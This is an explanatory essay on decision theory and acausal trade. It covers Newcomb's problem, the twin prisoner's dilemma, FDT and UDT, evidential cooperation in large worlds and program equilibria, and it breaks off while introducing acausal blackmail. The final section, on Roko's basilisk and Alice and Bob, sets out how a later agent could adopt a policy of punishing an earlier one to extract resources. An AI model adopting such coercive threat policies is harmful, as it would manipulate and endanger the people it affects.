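# Acausal trade and acausal blackmail as ideas that would be dangerous only if correct

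## Decision theory for choices that others predict

Acausal trade is a proposed exchange between agents who cannot contact or affect each other but can reason about each other's choices. Acausal blackmail replaces the offer with a threat, and its best-known case is Roko's basilisk, from 2010. Some people think understanding these ideas could harm you, but only if the reasoning behind them is correct.

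Arguments for acausal trade and acausal blackmail have to explain how someone you can never meet or communicate with could give you a reason to act. The proposed explanation starts from simpler cases, in which another party has already predicted what you will do, and it depends on how you should weigh your options once you know about the prediction.

### Newcomb's problem

Decision theorists usually rank options by expected utility. You list the ways things could turn out, multiply the value of each by its probability, and add up the results. With A for an act and S for a state of the world:

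EU(A) = the sum, over every S, of P(S if A) × U(A and S)

Nearly all of the difficulty is in P(S if A), the probability of a state S if you perform an act A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he may as well not study. He overlooks that studying makes passing more likely, so the probabilities have to depend on the act. But an act can bear on a state's probability either by helping to bring the state about or merely by being evidence for it. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, for example, that is some evidence that the next toss will too, though the first toss has no effect on the second. Studying both helps the student pass and is evidence that he will, and in most of life the two go together in this way.

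The physicist William Newcomb devised a case in which they differ, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A transparent box in front of you holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already made her prediction and left. She put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that you would one-box.

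Suppose you treat your own choice as evidence of what she predicted. Then if you one-box, there is a 99% chance that the million is there, and if you two-box, a 1% chance:

- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

That looks decisive, and the predictor doesn't need to be very good. With these sums, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff by this calculation if her accuracy is above 50.05%.

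A different calculation starts from the fact that the opaque box is already full or empty, and your choice cannot change that. If p is the probability that it is full, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which simplifies to p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. Decision theorists say that two-boxing "dominates", meaning that it does better in every state that your choice cannot influence.

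Making the predictor infallible doesn't settle the dispute over whether to take one box or both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of two-boxing reply that even someone who one-boxes in front of a perfect predictor would have done better by taking both.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

A second case has no predictor, so its puzzle cannot come from a predictor's strange powers, which people sometimes blame for the whole of Newcomb's problem. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an agent and her perfect psychological twin, who are in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000. If both defect, each receives $1,000. If one defects while the other cooperates, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator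 gets nothing. Both know that they reason in the same way, from the same considerations.

The philosopher David Lewis pointed out in 1979 that this is Newcomb's problem over again, and with these payoffs you can see it in the numbers. One table does for both:

| Your choice | Predictor expects one-boxing, or twin cooperates | Predictor expects two-boxing, or twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| One-box, or cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
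| Two-box, or defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

You can reason in the same two ways here. Whatever your twin does, you gain $1,000 by defecting, and your choice has no effect on hers. But she thinks as you do, so if you defect, she almost certainly will too, and you will each get $1,000 instead of the million you would each have got by cooperating.

Of the two cases, the twin case is closer to acausal trade. Each twin can do something the other values highly, at a cost to herself of $1,000, but the twins can't make a deal. If cooperating is right here, it is at least possible for two agents to benefit each other without any contact.

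### What each theory tells you to ask

Four decision theories matter for the rest of the argument. They differ in the question a follower of each asks before acting.

A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act that would cause the best outcome. To compare acts, she imagines changing her act and its effects while holding the rest of the world fixed. Her act cannot affect a prediction already made or the choice of a twin in another room, so she takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and defects against her twin in the prisoner's dilemma.

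A follower of evidential decision theory (EDT) treats her own act as evidence about the world and chooses the act that would be the best news to learn she had done. One-boxing is evidence that the opaque box contains the money, and cooperating is evidence that her twin cooperates too, so she one-boxes and cooperates.

Functional decision theory (FDT) is Yudkowsky and Soares's own proposal. An agent who follows it asks, in their words, "Which output of this decision procedure causes the best outcome?" She treats her deliberation as a calculation that may be running in more than one place. Her twin is running it too, and a good predictor has run it, or something very like it, to make the prediction. So when she imagines the calculation ending in "defect", she imagines her twin defecting as well. She one-boxes and cooperates, as a follower of EDT does, but for a different reason.

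Updateless decision theory (UDT) is closely related. Someone who follows it asks which policy she would have judged best in advance, where a policy is a rule that assigns an act to every observation she might make. She then does what that policy prescribes for the observation she has made. She also one-boxes and cooperates in these two problems.

CDT and EDT agents maximise different quantities. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) write the EDT agent's quantity as E[U | D = d], the expected utility given that her decision D turns out to be d. For CDT it is E[U | do(D = d)]. The "do" marks an intervention, which sets the decision by hand in the agent's model of the world and cuts its links to whatever would normally have produced it. With those links cut, the CDT agent's choice carries no information about the prediction.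 In their version of FDT, the agent instead intervenes on the rule that produces the decision, and the prediction depends on that rule.

### Two calculators

In FDT, an agent and her twin are linked even though neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares call this link subjunctive dependence and explain it with calculators. If two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe both compute 6288 + 1048, and you see one display 7336, you can be fairly sure that the other will too. Their designs may differ and no signal passes between them, but they compute the same function. When two systems compute the same function, the behaviour of each subjunctively depends on that function.

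You might suspect that this is ordinary causation at one remove. Any two calculators on Earth have a shared history, after all, and that could explain why they agree. Yudkowsky and Soares answer by moving the second calculator to the far side of the universe, where aliens built it after discovering arithmetic for themselves. The two displays still match, and now it is much less obvious that a common cause explains the match. (Most of the interest for acausal trade lies in that version, since distant strangers are the people you would be trading with.)

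Not every correlation matters to the decision. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would still have left Tokyo's pink. A dependence that does matter doesn't have to be perfect. A cosmic ray might corrupt one calculator, and a predictor might have a slightly wrong model of you. Such errors weaken the dependence without removing it, so a predictor who is right 99% of the time still has something like a copy of your reasoning in her head.

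FDT and EDT also differ here, although they agree about Newcomb and the twins. Imagine a world in which smoking is harmless, but a lesion both makes people love smoking and, 99% of the time, gives them a fatal cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to you and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000. On the standard reading, a follower of EDT abstains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. A follower of FDT smokes because the lesion doesn't compute anything about her decision, so she has no reason to imagine it changing when her decision changes. Yudkowsky and Soares think this example is badly confused, since an agent who notices her own craving already has the evidence whether or not she smokes, and they would like philosophers to stop using it. The example still shows that EDT counts any correlation that remains after accounting for what you already know, while FDT counts only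 those that run through the decision procedure.

This advantage comes with a gap in FDT's foundations. Your decision function has only one output for a given input. To weigh the alternatives, you have to ask what would follow if it had a different output, which is a bit like asking what would follow if 6288 + 1048 were not 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of such reasoning, and call this the theory's main drawback compared with CDT. They add that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be impossible. MacDermott and colleagues are more pessimistic, and think nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an FDT agent would find out what she needs to know. There is also disagreement about whether links of this kind should guide a choice at all.

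### Choosing a policy before you look

UDT began with *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post by Wei Dai on the online forum LessWrong (Dai, 2009). Dai asked readers to imagine being a decision algorithm, S, which receives an input and must return an output. When S returns an output, every program that calls S gets that output, and so does every program that calls a different but logically equivalent algorithm. Dai counted the consequences in both kinds of program. He treated the physical universe as one more program that contains S.

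Dai first had the agent pick the best output for the input it received, but later had it pick the best policy as a whole. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an encyclopedia entry on the forum LessWrong, illustrates why. Someone flips a coin, shows you the result and lets you choose $10 or $20, but you get nothing unless you would have made the same choice had the coin landed the other way. An agent who considers only the result she sees can take $10 because she expects that she would have taken $10 on the other result, while an agent who chooses one policy for both results always takes $20.

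An "updateless" agent doesn't let an observation narrow down the possibilities she cares about when she chooses. For example, suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and the predictor put $1 million in the second box if and only if it predicted that you would leave the $1,000 in the first box on seeing the second one full. You see the million and must decide whether to take the $1,000 as well.

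When both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent and the million is visible, followers of CDT take both, because their choice can't change what is already inside. Followers of EDT also take both in this version, because once they can see the million, their choice gives them no further evidence about whether it is there. Followers of UDT leave the thousand. They judge the policy from before they saw the boxes, and people whose policy is to take both rarely find the million there. FDT gives the same advice, and in Yudkowsky and Soares's account, the agent's reasoning still holds while she is looking at the money.

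MacDermott and colleagues work out what each theory advises across these problems. They think that FDT and UDT are probably meant to track the same links, so the last two rows agree:

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Twin prisoner's dilemma | Newcomb with both boxes transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Two-box | Defect | Two-box |
| EDT | One-box | Cooperate | Two-box |
| FDT | One-box | Cooperate | One-box |
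| UDT | One-box | Cooperate | One-box |

### Precommitment

Precommitment means binding yourself now to an act you might not want to perform later. A follower of CDT has good reason to precommit to one-boxing, even though she thinks one-boxing itself is a mistake.

In the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem, suppose someone offers a CDT agent a contract the day before the predictor makes the prediction. Signing it would bind her to take only one box. Because signing would causally affect the prediction, she can count that effect in her decision. If she signs, she expects $990,000. If she doesn't, she knows that she will take both boxes and that the predictor will very likely foresee this, so she expects $11,000. She would therefore pay up to $979,000 for the contract. If someone offered it the day after the prediction, she wouldn't take it even for free, because it could then only cost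 her $1,000.

So under CDT, the value of binding yourself depends on whether you do it early enough to influence the prediction. "Counterfactual mugging", another of the cases behind UDT, shows how sharp this cutoff is. A very good predictor flips a coin. On heads, it asks you for $100. On tails, it pays you $10,000, provided that it predicts you would have paid on heads. Before the flip, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, or $4,950. Suppose that the predictor works by scanning you and running a copy. According to LessWrong's entry, a CDT agent will agree to pay if you ask her before the scan, because her commitment then affects what the copy does. If you ask her after the scan, she refuses, even though she still doesn't know how the coin landed.

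A CDT agent can get close to FDT's results in Newcomb's problem by precommitting before the predictor scans her. But precommitment doesn't help her trade with a party that nothing she does can ever reach, because no commitment, however early, can affect what that party does.

Followers of FDT and UDT don't need the contract. They act as they would have wanted to bind themselves to act, whether or not anyone gave them the chance, and a competent predictor can foresee this. Yudkowsky and Soares count this strongly in FDT's favour and claim that it also lets such agents resist blackmail. They find it hard to accept that the correct theory of rational choice would advise people to abandon it before the next dilemma. Some causal decision theorists do accept that. On the view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, it can be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box and still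 irrational to one-box, because preparing for a problem and acting within it are evaluated separately.

Philosophers have not settled which of these theories is right. According to the same encyclopedia, CDT is the prevailing view among those who distinguish it from EDT. Its defenders say that Newcomb's problem rewards irrational people. *On Functional Decision Theory* (Schwarz 2018) likewise argues that taking both transparent boxes is rational, even though nearly everyone who irrationally takes one gets a million dollars. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a theory of rational choice is flawed if it reliably leaves its followers poorer.

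## How agents who never interact could trade

Perfect psychological twins are an easy case, because each can be sure that the other thinks exactly as she does. Distant strangers can't be sure of this, so a proponent of acausal trade has to explain why agents who are only somewhat alike, or who are nothing alike but can predict each other, might still have reason to do each other favours.

### Superrationality

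In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter tried a version of the twins' problem on twenty of his friends, with prize money from the magazine *Scientific American*. *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter 1985) reprints the letter he sent them. Each friend had to phone in C for cooperate or D for defect, without consulting anyone, and that choice would count as a move against each of the other nineteen. In each pairing, two cooperators would get $3 each and two defectors $1 each, while a defector paired with a cooperator would get $5 and the cooperator nothing. If everyone cooperated, each would get $57, and if everyone defected, $19.

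Hofstadter hoped that they would all cooperate. He argued that if the question has a rational answer, it is the same for everyone, just as two schoolchildren who correctly divide 507 by 13 both get 39. So either all rational players cooperate or all of them defect, and a player who sees this only has to ask which outcome she prefers. He called a group of reasoners "superrational" if they are rational, rely on one another to be rational, rely on one another to rely on this, and so on. He thought such a player should cooperate even if the others' sealed answers were already in front of her.

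Fourteen of Hofstadter's friends defected and six cooperated, which earned the defectors $43 each and the cooperators $15. Even the cooperators are poor evidence for superrationality. One of them had flipped a coin, and another didn't want to go on record in an international journal as a defector. One defector came close to Hofstadter's reasoning by assuming that the others thought as he did. He noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time and concluded that about a third of them would cooperate. But he then treated that number as fixed and defected, since defecting earns more against any fixed number of cooperators.

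The argument also has a gap that would remain even if the friends had been better informed. A follower of CDT can agree that all rational players give the same answer, while thinking that the answer is D and that this is unfortunate.

Similarity can also work against cooperation. Bob Wolf, a mathematician and friend of Hofstadter's, imagined twenty people in separate cubicles, each with a button. Anyone who pushes gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but a single push leaves those who held back with nothing. Hofstadter thought it obvious that you should hold back, but Wolf said he would push. If each of the other nineteen independently has a 12% chance of pushing, pushing pays more on average. And if you waver, people like you are probably wavering too, which is a reason to waver more. Hofstadter called this "reverberant doubt".

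Drescher (2006), in *Good and Real*, defended cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma on grounds close to Hofstadter's. Whichever choice is right for you is also right for the other party. Your cooperation can't cause theirs, but it can entail it, and Drescher thinks you may count it as a means to that end. Hofstadter had admitted that "choice" is an odd word for something that logic compels. Drescher addressed a worry of this kind in a 2009 talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, arguing that people are machines that make choices and that choice is possible even in a deterministic universe.

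Both relied on the two parties being alike. Contributors to LessWrong dropped that requirement in a wiki entry that Joshua Fox and others began in 2012. Their traders can have different minds and goals, and no direct evidence of each other's existence, as long as each can predict what the other will do. An encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum (2020), a site for people interested in effective altruism, also bases its definition of acausal trade on prediction and calls the idea "speculative".

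### What a trade needs

For two agents without contact to trade, four things have to be true of each of them:

- It believes that the other exists, or at least that the other may well exist.
- It knows roughly what the other wants.
- It can supply some of this, at a cost to itself that is smaller than the benefit to the other.
- Its choice has a link to the other's choice, so that the other is more likely to give if it gives.

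Although nothing can travel between the agents, you can meet the third condition by changing your own surroundings in a way the other agent would approve of. This benefits the other agent only if it cares about what happens where you are. A being that wants only its own pleasure is no use as a partner, because you can't do anything for it.

Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) argues that many agents in distant parts of the universe could meet these conditions. In one of his examples, you care only about reducing suffering, and little is left where you live. You can reduce it slightly further, which is worth 1 to you, or build a flourishing society full of art and science, which is worth 100 to agents elsewhere who care about such things. Far away, someone who cares about art lives in a world already full of it, where there is still plenty of suffering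 she could easily relieve. You would both do better by your own standards if each of you worked on what the other wants.

People could care about a world they will never see, much as they are already distressed by the suffering of people in countries they will never visit and of people who died centuries ago.

The fourth condition, the link, is the contentious one, and you can calculate how strong it has to be. The following numbers are purely illustrative. You and a distant agent each have 100 units of some resource. A unit is worth 1 to its owner if the owner keeps it, and 3 to the other agent if the owner spends it on the other's goals. Each of you can keep everything or give half. Your payoffs are:

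| Your choice | The other gives half | The other keeps everything |
|---|---|---|
| Give half | 200 | 50 |
| Keep everything | 250 | 100 |

If both of you give, you each end up with 200 instead of 100. But whatever the other agent does, you are 50 better off if you keep everything, so this is another prisoner's dilemma.

Let p be the probability that the other agent gives if you give, and let q be the probability that it gives if you keep. Then:

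- Giving is worth 50 + 150p.
- Keeping is worth 100 + 150q.

Giving is better when 150p − 150q is more than 50, so giving must raise the probability that the other agent gives by more than 1/3 (p − q > 1/3).

A follower of CDT thinks that her giving cannot cause the other agent to give. She therefore uses the same probability on both lines, so p − q is zero and giving leaves her 50 worse off whatever that probability is. For a follower of EDT or FDT, p − q can be large, though under FDT only a link through her decision procedure counts.

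The one-third figure comes from the rate of exchange, not the size of the gift. If each unit were worth 10 to the other agent, a rise of more than one tenth would be enough. Doubt about whether the other agent exists raises the threshold. If you think it has an even chance of existing, your giving must raise the probability that it gives, supposing it exists, by more than two thirds. If you think the chance is below one third, even a perfect link between your choice and its choice isn't enough.

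There are two main accounts of how a link this strong might arise. In one, similar reasoners make matching choices, as the twins do. In the other, each agent predicts what the other will do and makes its gift depend on that prediction.

### Matching choices in a large universe

Oesterheld's proposal, now called "evidential cooperation in large worlds" (ECL), relies on matching choices. He starts from the claim that the universe is probably vast, perhaps infinite, and that some of its inhabitants think about problems like these much as we do but want different things. Our choices are evidence about theirs only if they reason somewhat like us, and we would have little to trade if they shared all our goals.

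Oesterheld thinks even a loose match between agents can make cooperation worthwhile. He describes a donation game in which twenty people each choose between adding $5 to their own payoff and cooperating, which adds $2 to the payoff of everybody else. If your cooperating raises each of the other nineteen's chance of cooperating by d, you gain 19 × $2 × d on average and give up $5, so cooperating is worthwhile once d is above about 13 percentage points. With a thousand participants, about a quarter of a percentage point is enough. He suggests that 99.99% of distant agents may have no link to us, but if your cooperating still raised the chance of cooperation by one percentage point for each of a billion others, you could expect ten million more cooperators.

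This looks a little like Pascal's mugging, the puzzle in which a huge prize outweighs a tiny chance of winning it. Oesterheld replies that the many small chances are nearly independent, so they add up to a near-certain benefit, just as a large box of balls will almost certainly contain some blue ones if each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being blue. That is true if each distant agent has its own small chance of matching you, but not if your 1% is the chance that the whole idea is right. In that case, there is a 1% chance that the link holds for a great many agents at once and a 99% chance that it holds for none of them.

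Oesterheld's own calculation shows a second limit to the appeal to large numbers. Suppose n agents always choose alike, and each can either produce a benefit b for itself or a benefit B for each of k others picked at random. If they all help others, you can expect to be picked k times in total, so helping is better when k × B is greater than b, whatever the value of n. In the 100-unit example, each gift goes to one recipient, so you would still need a rise of one third with a million partners instead of one. More partners reduce the required rise only when one gift benefits many agents at once. Agents with impersonal goals can meet that condition, because if you want there to be less suffering anywhere, every contribution to that goal counts as a gift to you, whoever makes it.

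In ECL, the agents you help also don't have to be the ones who help you. You might cooperate with agents who could never help you, because doing so is evidence that other agents, whom you can't help, are cooperating with you. In ordinary trade you usually want to know whether the other party will pay, but in ECL all that matters is how many agents cooperate if you do, regardless of how many don't.

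A player who reasons his way to an exemption from cooperating should expect other players to do the same. Oesterheld imagines a player called Dennis who decides that the rational policy is "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". Only Dennis has this reason to like the policy, which is that it serves him, but another player, Dana, has a matching reason to exempt herself.

A more serious difficulty is that information can destroy the link between your choice and other people's. In another of Oesterheld's cases, you are about to post your answer in the donation game when a postal worker, who is almost always right, tells you that eighteen of the nineteen other players will defect. Your own choice now gives you hardly any further evidence about theirs, so you may as well defect. Everyone else gets similar news and does the same. Oesterheld's solution, which is also the idea behind UDT, is to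 act on the policy you would have chosen before you heard the news. For anyone who doesn't accept that, ECL works only if you know enough about distant agents to tell what they want, but not so much that you already know what they will do.

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, gave the idea a formal model. Agents live in separate universes and come in types. An agent's type covers its values and the resources and options available to it. Knowing only its own type, an agent has beliefs about how common the other types are. With n agents in all, the expected utility for an agent of type t is:

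EU(t) = what it produces for itself + (n − 1) × the sum, over every type s, of P(s if t) × what an agent of type s produces for type t

Here P(s if t) is the probability that an agent of type t assigns to any other agent being of type s. When n is large, the second part is much larger than the first, so what you do with your own resources matters almost entirely because other agents of your type are probably all doing the same.

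A compromise therefore benefits your type if you expect to gain more from other types' cooperation than you lose from your own type's. In the 100-unit example, suppose there are two types, and everyone of both types gives if you do. You then gain 150 from each agent of the other type and lose 50 from each agent of your own type, since it gives away half of what it would have spent on your shared goals. Giving benefits you if you think that more than a quarter of the other agents are of the other type. If you are certain that every agent is of your own type, no trade is possible.

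Treutlein also asks which outcomes would be stable. The usual test is Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own action. If each agent's payoff is the sum of what every agent contributes to it, the only Nash equilibria here are those in which all the agents pursue their own goals and ignore each other. So Treutlein turns to the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's idea of "dependency equilibrium", in which the agents' beliefs allow for links between their actions, and each agent does what is best given what its action indicates about the others. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma can be a dependency equilibrium.

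Treutlein then proves that any outcome that improves on a Nash equilibrium for some agents and makes nobody worse off is a dependency equilibrium. This shows that acausal cooperation is at least coherent. But many deals meet this condition, and you can't tell from the theorem which of them your choice is evidence for.

The model has other limits. Treutlein assumes a finite number of agents, although the universe is most likely to be large enough for ECL if it is infinite. He also assumes that the agents follow EDT and make a single, final decision. He doesn't try to explain what makes two agents' decisions depend on each other, so his results describe what could follow if such links exist. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published Oesterheld's paper, says in its *Overview* of work on ECL that ECL is not currently one of its research priorities.

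### Predicting an agent who is predicting you

Agents whose minds work differently can make little use of matching choices, but they might do better with a conditional policy, such as "give if I predict that the other agent gives". Suppose, in the 100-unit example, that the distant agent follows this policy and predicts you correctly 90% of the time. It then gives with probability 0.9 if you give and 0.1 if you keep. The difference of 0.8 is well above the required one third, and any accuracy above two thirds would be enough.

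If you adopt the same policy, the obvious way to predict the other agent is to simulate it, but it is deciding by simulating you. Your simulation of it has to contain a simulation of you, which contains another simulation of it, and neither of you ever reaches an answer. The writer Martin Gardner, a friend of Hofstadter's, complained of these "endless regresses" before he gave up and defected.

Treutlein thinks this difficulty affects ECL as well. To work out what a similar but not identical agent would do in your position, you have to consider what it will conclude about you. You make part of your choice while forming beliefs about the other agent, so you can't settle those beliefs first and then choose. He therefore sees no principled line between ECL and trade by mutual simulation.

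Computer scientists have studied the regress in program games, where they can prove results about it. In a program game, each player submits a program to play for her. Each program receives the others' source code and then outputs a move. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, review the ways of writing such programs and add their own.

Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 solution has programs compare their code instead of simulating each other. A program known as CliqueBot cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Two players who both submit CliqueBot get mutual cooperation, and neither can gain by submitting anything else, so they are in a "program equilibrium". Tennenholtz proved that programs of this general kind can sustain any set of payoffs the players could reach by some combination of strategies,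 provided each player gets at least her "minimax" payoff, the lowest the others can hold her to when she responds as well as she can. Game theorists call results of this form folk theorems.

In the 100-unit example, the minimax payoff is 100, since you can always keep everything. An outcome in which both agents get 200 therefore qualifies. An outcome in which you always give half and the other agent gives half only if a coin lands heads also qualifies, though you average 125 and the other agent averages 225.

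CliqueBot is brittle. If a programmer in another community writes the same program with one line in a different order, the two versions defect against each other. This makes CliqueBot almost useless to agents who have never met, because they would have to write identical code independently.

FairBot, which Barasz and colleagues described in 2014, responds to what the other program does, not how it is written. It searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate, and cooperates if and only if it finds one. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, prevents another regress when two FairBots meet, in which each would wait for a proof about the other. The theorem concerns formal systems strong enough to reason about their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if there is a proof of S, then S is true", then it can prove S.

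Let S be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If S had a proof, each program would find a proof that the other cooperates and would then cooperate, making S true. The proof system can formalize this reasoning, so it can prove "if there is a proof of S, then S is true". By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove S, and both programs will find the proof and cooperate if they have enough time to search. Against a program that always defects, FairBot finds no proof of cooperation and defects too.

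FairBot works even when people write their programs differently, but it must be able to prove things about the other program. Cooper and colleagues point out that if the other program is a large neural network, proving anything about its output may be difficult or impossible.

You can run a neural network, though, even if you can't prove anything about it, so simulation is still attractive if the regress can be stopped. In 2019 Oesterheld found a simple way of stopping it. His program cooperates straight away with some small probability, say 5%. Otherwise it simulates the other program and copies what it does. If two such programs meet, each level of simulation has a 5% chance of being the last, so the chain ends after about twenty runs on average. The program at the bottom cooperates without simulating anything, the one above copies it, and so on up to the top. The drawback is that the program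 occasionally cooperates with a defector, which in the 100-unit example would lose you 2.5 units on average.

This doesn't carry over well to three or more players. A program that simulates two others 95% of the time starts 1.9 new simulations on average, and each of those starts 1.9 more, so the number grows exponentially. Simulating one randomly chosen player avoids this, but then you may not know whom to blame. Cooper and colleagues describe a game in which two players must act together to deter the third from defecting, and one of them does this by defecting herself. Someone who simulates her and sees her defect can't tell whether she is cheating or punishing a cheat.

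Their own programs avoid this by treating the game as if it had many rounds. Each program picks at random which round it is in. In the first round it acts at once, and in a later round it simulates all the players in earlier rounds. It places the simulated programs in those rounds by controlling the random numbers they receive. The simulations always move back towards the first round, so they end, and the program gets a history that shows who defected first.

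If these programs all have access to the same random numbers, they can sustain any achievable payoffs that leave every player strictly above her minimax. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared random numbers, no simulation-based program can sustain all the payoffs in Tennenholtz's theorem. Exactly which payoffs such programs can sustain is still an open question. Agents with no contact have no obvious source of shared random numbers, so the weaker results seem to be the ones that apply to acausal trade. However, Cooper and colleagues recover a folk theorem without shared randomness for games in which each player's payoff is the sum of separate contributions from each player. Oesterheld and Treutlein think that payoffs between causally separate agents would often take this form, because what one agent does in its own region doesn't alter the effects of what another does elsewhere.

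So the regress itself doesn't seem to rule out acausal trade. A bigger obstacle is that the programs in these games receive each other's source code, while a distant agent would have to work out equivalent information about a mind it has never observed. Treutlein expects that only superhuman AI systems could do this, though he thinks humans might be able to take part in ECL.

### Uncertain partners and unequal shares

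Stuart Armstrong felt that he had never really understood acausal trade, so he wrote a series of posts to work it out. In *Acausal trade*, Armstrong (2017) imagines separate rooms, each with some probability of containing an agent. Each agent acts only in its own room, where it can give up some of what it wants to produce something that agents in other rooms want. The agents never meet and may be unsure what the others value. He leaves out infinite universes and assumes that fair trades benefit both sides equally.

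He also rules out deals from "before existence", in which you owe something to values that you might have had if things had gone differently. Allowing them could change the subject completely, since every agent might then end up maximising one universal utility function. (Oesterheld is more sympathetic to that way of thinking, and considers weighing everyone's goals as if you didn't yet know which agent you would be.)

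Armstrong derives an effect he calls the "double decrease" from this model. Suppose that two agents can each raise the other's utility, but that doing so gets steadily harder. Once an agent has raised the other's utility by x, raising it further lowers the agent's own utility by x per unit. If both are certain that the other exists, each continues until the loss per unit reaches 1. Each has then lost 1/2 and receives 1, for a net gain of 1/2.

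Now suppose that each thinks there is only a probability q that the other exists. A unit of benefit from the other agent is then worth only q in expectation, so each stops when the cost per unit reaches q:

- The cost of raising the other's utility by q is q²/2.
- The expected benefit is q × q, or q², because the other agent exists with probability q and, if it exists, gives q.
- The expected gain is q² − q²/2, or q²/2.

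Halving the probability that your partner exists cuts the gain to a quarter, because the partner is less likely to exist and, if it does exist, it does less for you since it has the same doubts about you. At a probability of one in ten, only a hundredth of the gain is left.

The steepness of the drop depends on how quickly agents lose value as they give up more resources. Treutlein gets a roughly quadratic fall when the value of resources grows with their square root. When it grows with their logarithm, the first few units spent on a neglected goal are worth so much that doubt about partners reduces the gains from trade less. If you have fewer partners but are certain of each one, the gains may fall only in proportion to the number of partners.

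Armstrong had expected to find subtle theoretical problems, and concluded that most of the problems are practical. Agents may be so varied that you can't guess which ones exist, or their goals may leave little room for a bargain. Their ideas of fairness may clash, and their designers may have built some of them not to trade at all. On the other side, the number of possible agents could be so enormous that a good deal of trade happens anyway. But you would be estimating all of this from your own armchair, with no partner to correct you. (The mathematician Andrew Critch looks instead to norms that many civilisations might arrive at independently.)

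Even two agents who are each sure the other will cooperate have to settle on the terms. In an example from Treutlein, Alice has 10 units to spend and Bob has 5. Every unit spent on Alice's goals is worth 1 to her, wherever it is spent. Bob's goals have diminishing returns, and x units spent on them in one place are worth √(2x) to him. If both ignore each other, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.16. But nothing is then spent on Bob's goals where Alice lives, so a small amount spent there would benefit him a lot.

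For an efficient trade, Alice and Bob should each spend the same amount on Bob's goals and the rest on Alice's. Both gain from the trade if that amount is between 1.25 and 2.5 units. At 1.5 units each, Alice gets 12 and Bob about 3.46. At 2.25 units each, Alice gets 10.5 and Bob about 4.24. Alice prefers the smaller amount and Bob the larger, and they can't discuss which to choose.

One proposal is for all the traders to maximise the same weighted sum of their utilities. Treutlein shows that this is necessary for an efficient outcome, one where nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. The weights are hard to choose because multiplying all of an agent's utilities by 100 doesn't change its preferences, but would make it count for 100 times as much in the sum. You could first put everyone's utilities on a common scale, but Treutlein objects that this can leave some traders worse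 off than if they had never traded.

Treutlein prefers the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the traders' gains over what they would have had without a deal. Alice and Bob would each spend about 1.85 units on Bob's goals, which gives Alice about 11.3 and Bob about 3.84. He hopes this solution is simple and principled enough for agents to settle on independently, as two people who lose each other in a city might both go to the main station. He doesn't claim that agents must accept it.

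With more than two traders, some may do better by making a deal among themselves. Treutlein finds that this sometimes makes the Nash bargaining solution unstable. When payoffs are sums of separate contributions, there is always some deal that no group would want to leave, if a group that leaves expects the others to do the worst they can while still pursuing their own goals efficiently. If it expects them to go back to ignoring everyone else, there may be no such deal. The terms also depend on what would happen without an agreement, so each trader has a reason to make that outcome worse for the others.

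## How the same reasoning produces a threat

If links between choices let distant agents exchange favours, they would seem to let those agents threaten each other too. A trader may have nothing to offer except not causing a harm that she would otherwise have no reason to cause.

### Alice and Bob

LessWrong's entry on Roko's basilisk explains the idea with two agents who live at different times, Alice first and Bob later. Alice has Bob's complete source code, so she knows that he will do things she likes if she has left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she hasn't. If she is certain that he will exist, she seems to have a reason to leave him the money, even though he has never contacted her.

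Whether Bob can threaten Alice like this depends on how he makes decisions. Say the money is worth 100 to him and punishing Alice would leave him 5 worse off. By the time he exists, she has already paid or refused. If she refused and Bob follows CDT, he leaves her alone, because punishing her would make him worse off and couldn't change what she did. Alice can see this in his code too, so she keeps her money.

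Bob can't solve this by precommitting, because he doesn't exist until after Alice has chosen. While she is still deciding, his builders could design him to punish her, but that would be an ordinary threat from the builders.

If Bob follows UDT, he compares policies. If his policy is to punish refusal, Alice foresees the punishment and pays, so he gets 100. If his policy is never to punish, she foresees that too and he gets nothing. He therefore adopts the policy of punishing, which he never has to carry out if she pays. If Bob follows FDT, he reaches the same answer, because when he imagines his decision procedure ending in "don't punish", he also imagines that Alice foresaw this and kept her money.

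This all assumes that Alice gives in to threats she believes. If she would refuse whatever Bob did, his policy of punishing her would lose him 5 and gain him nothing.

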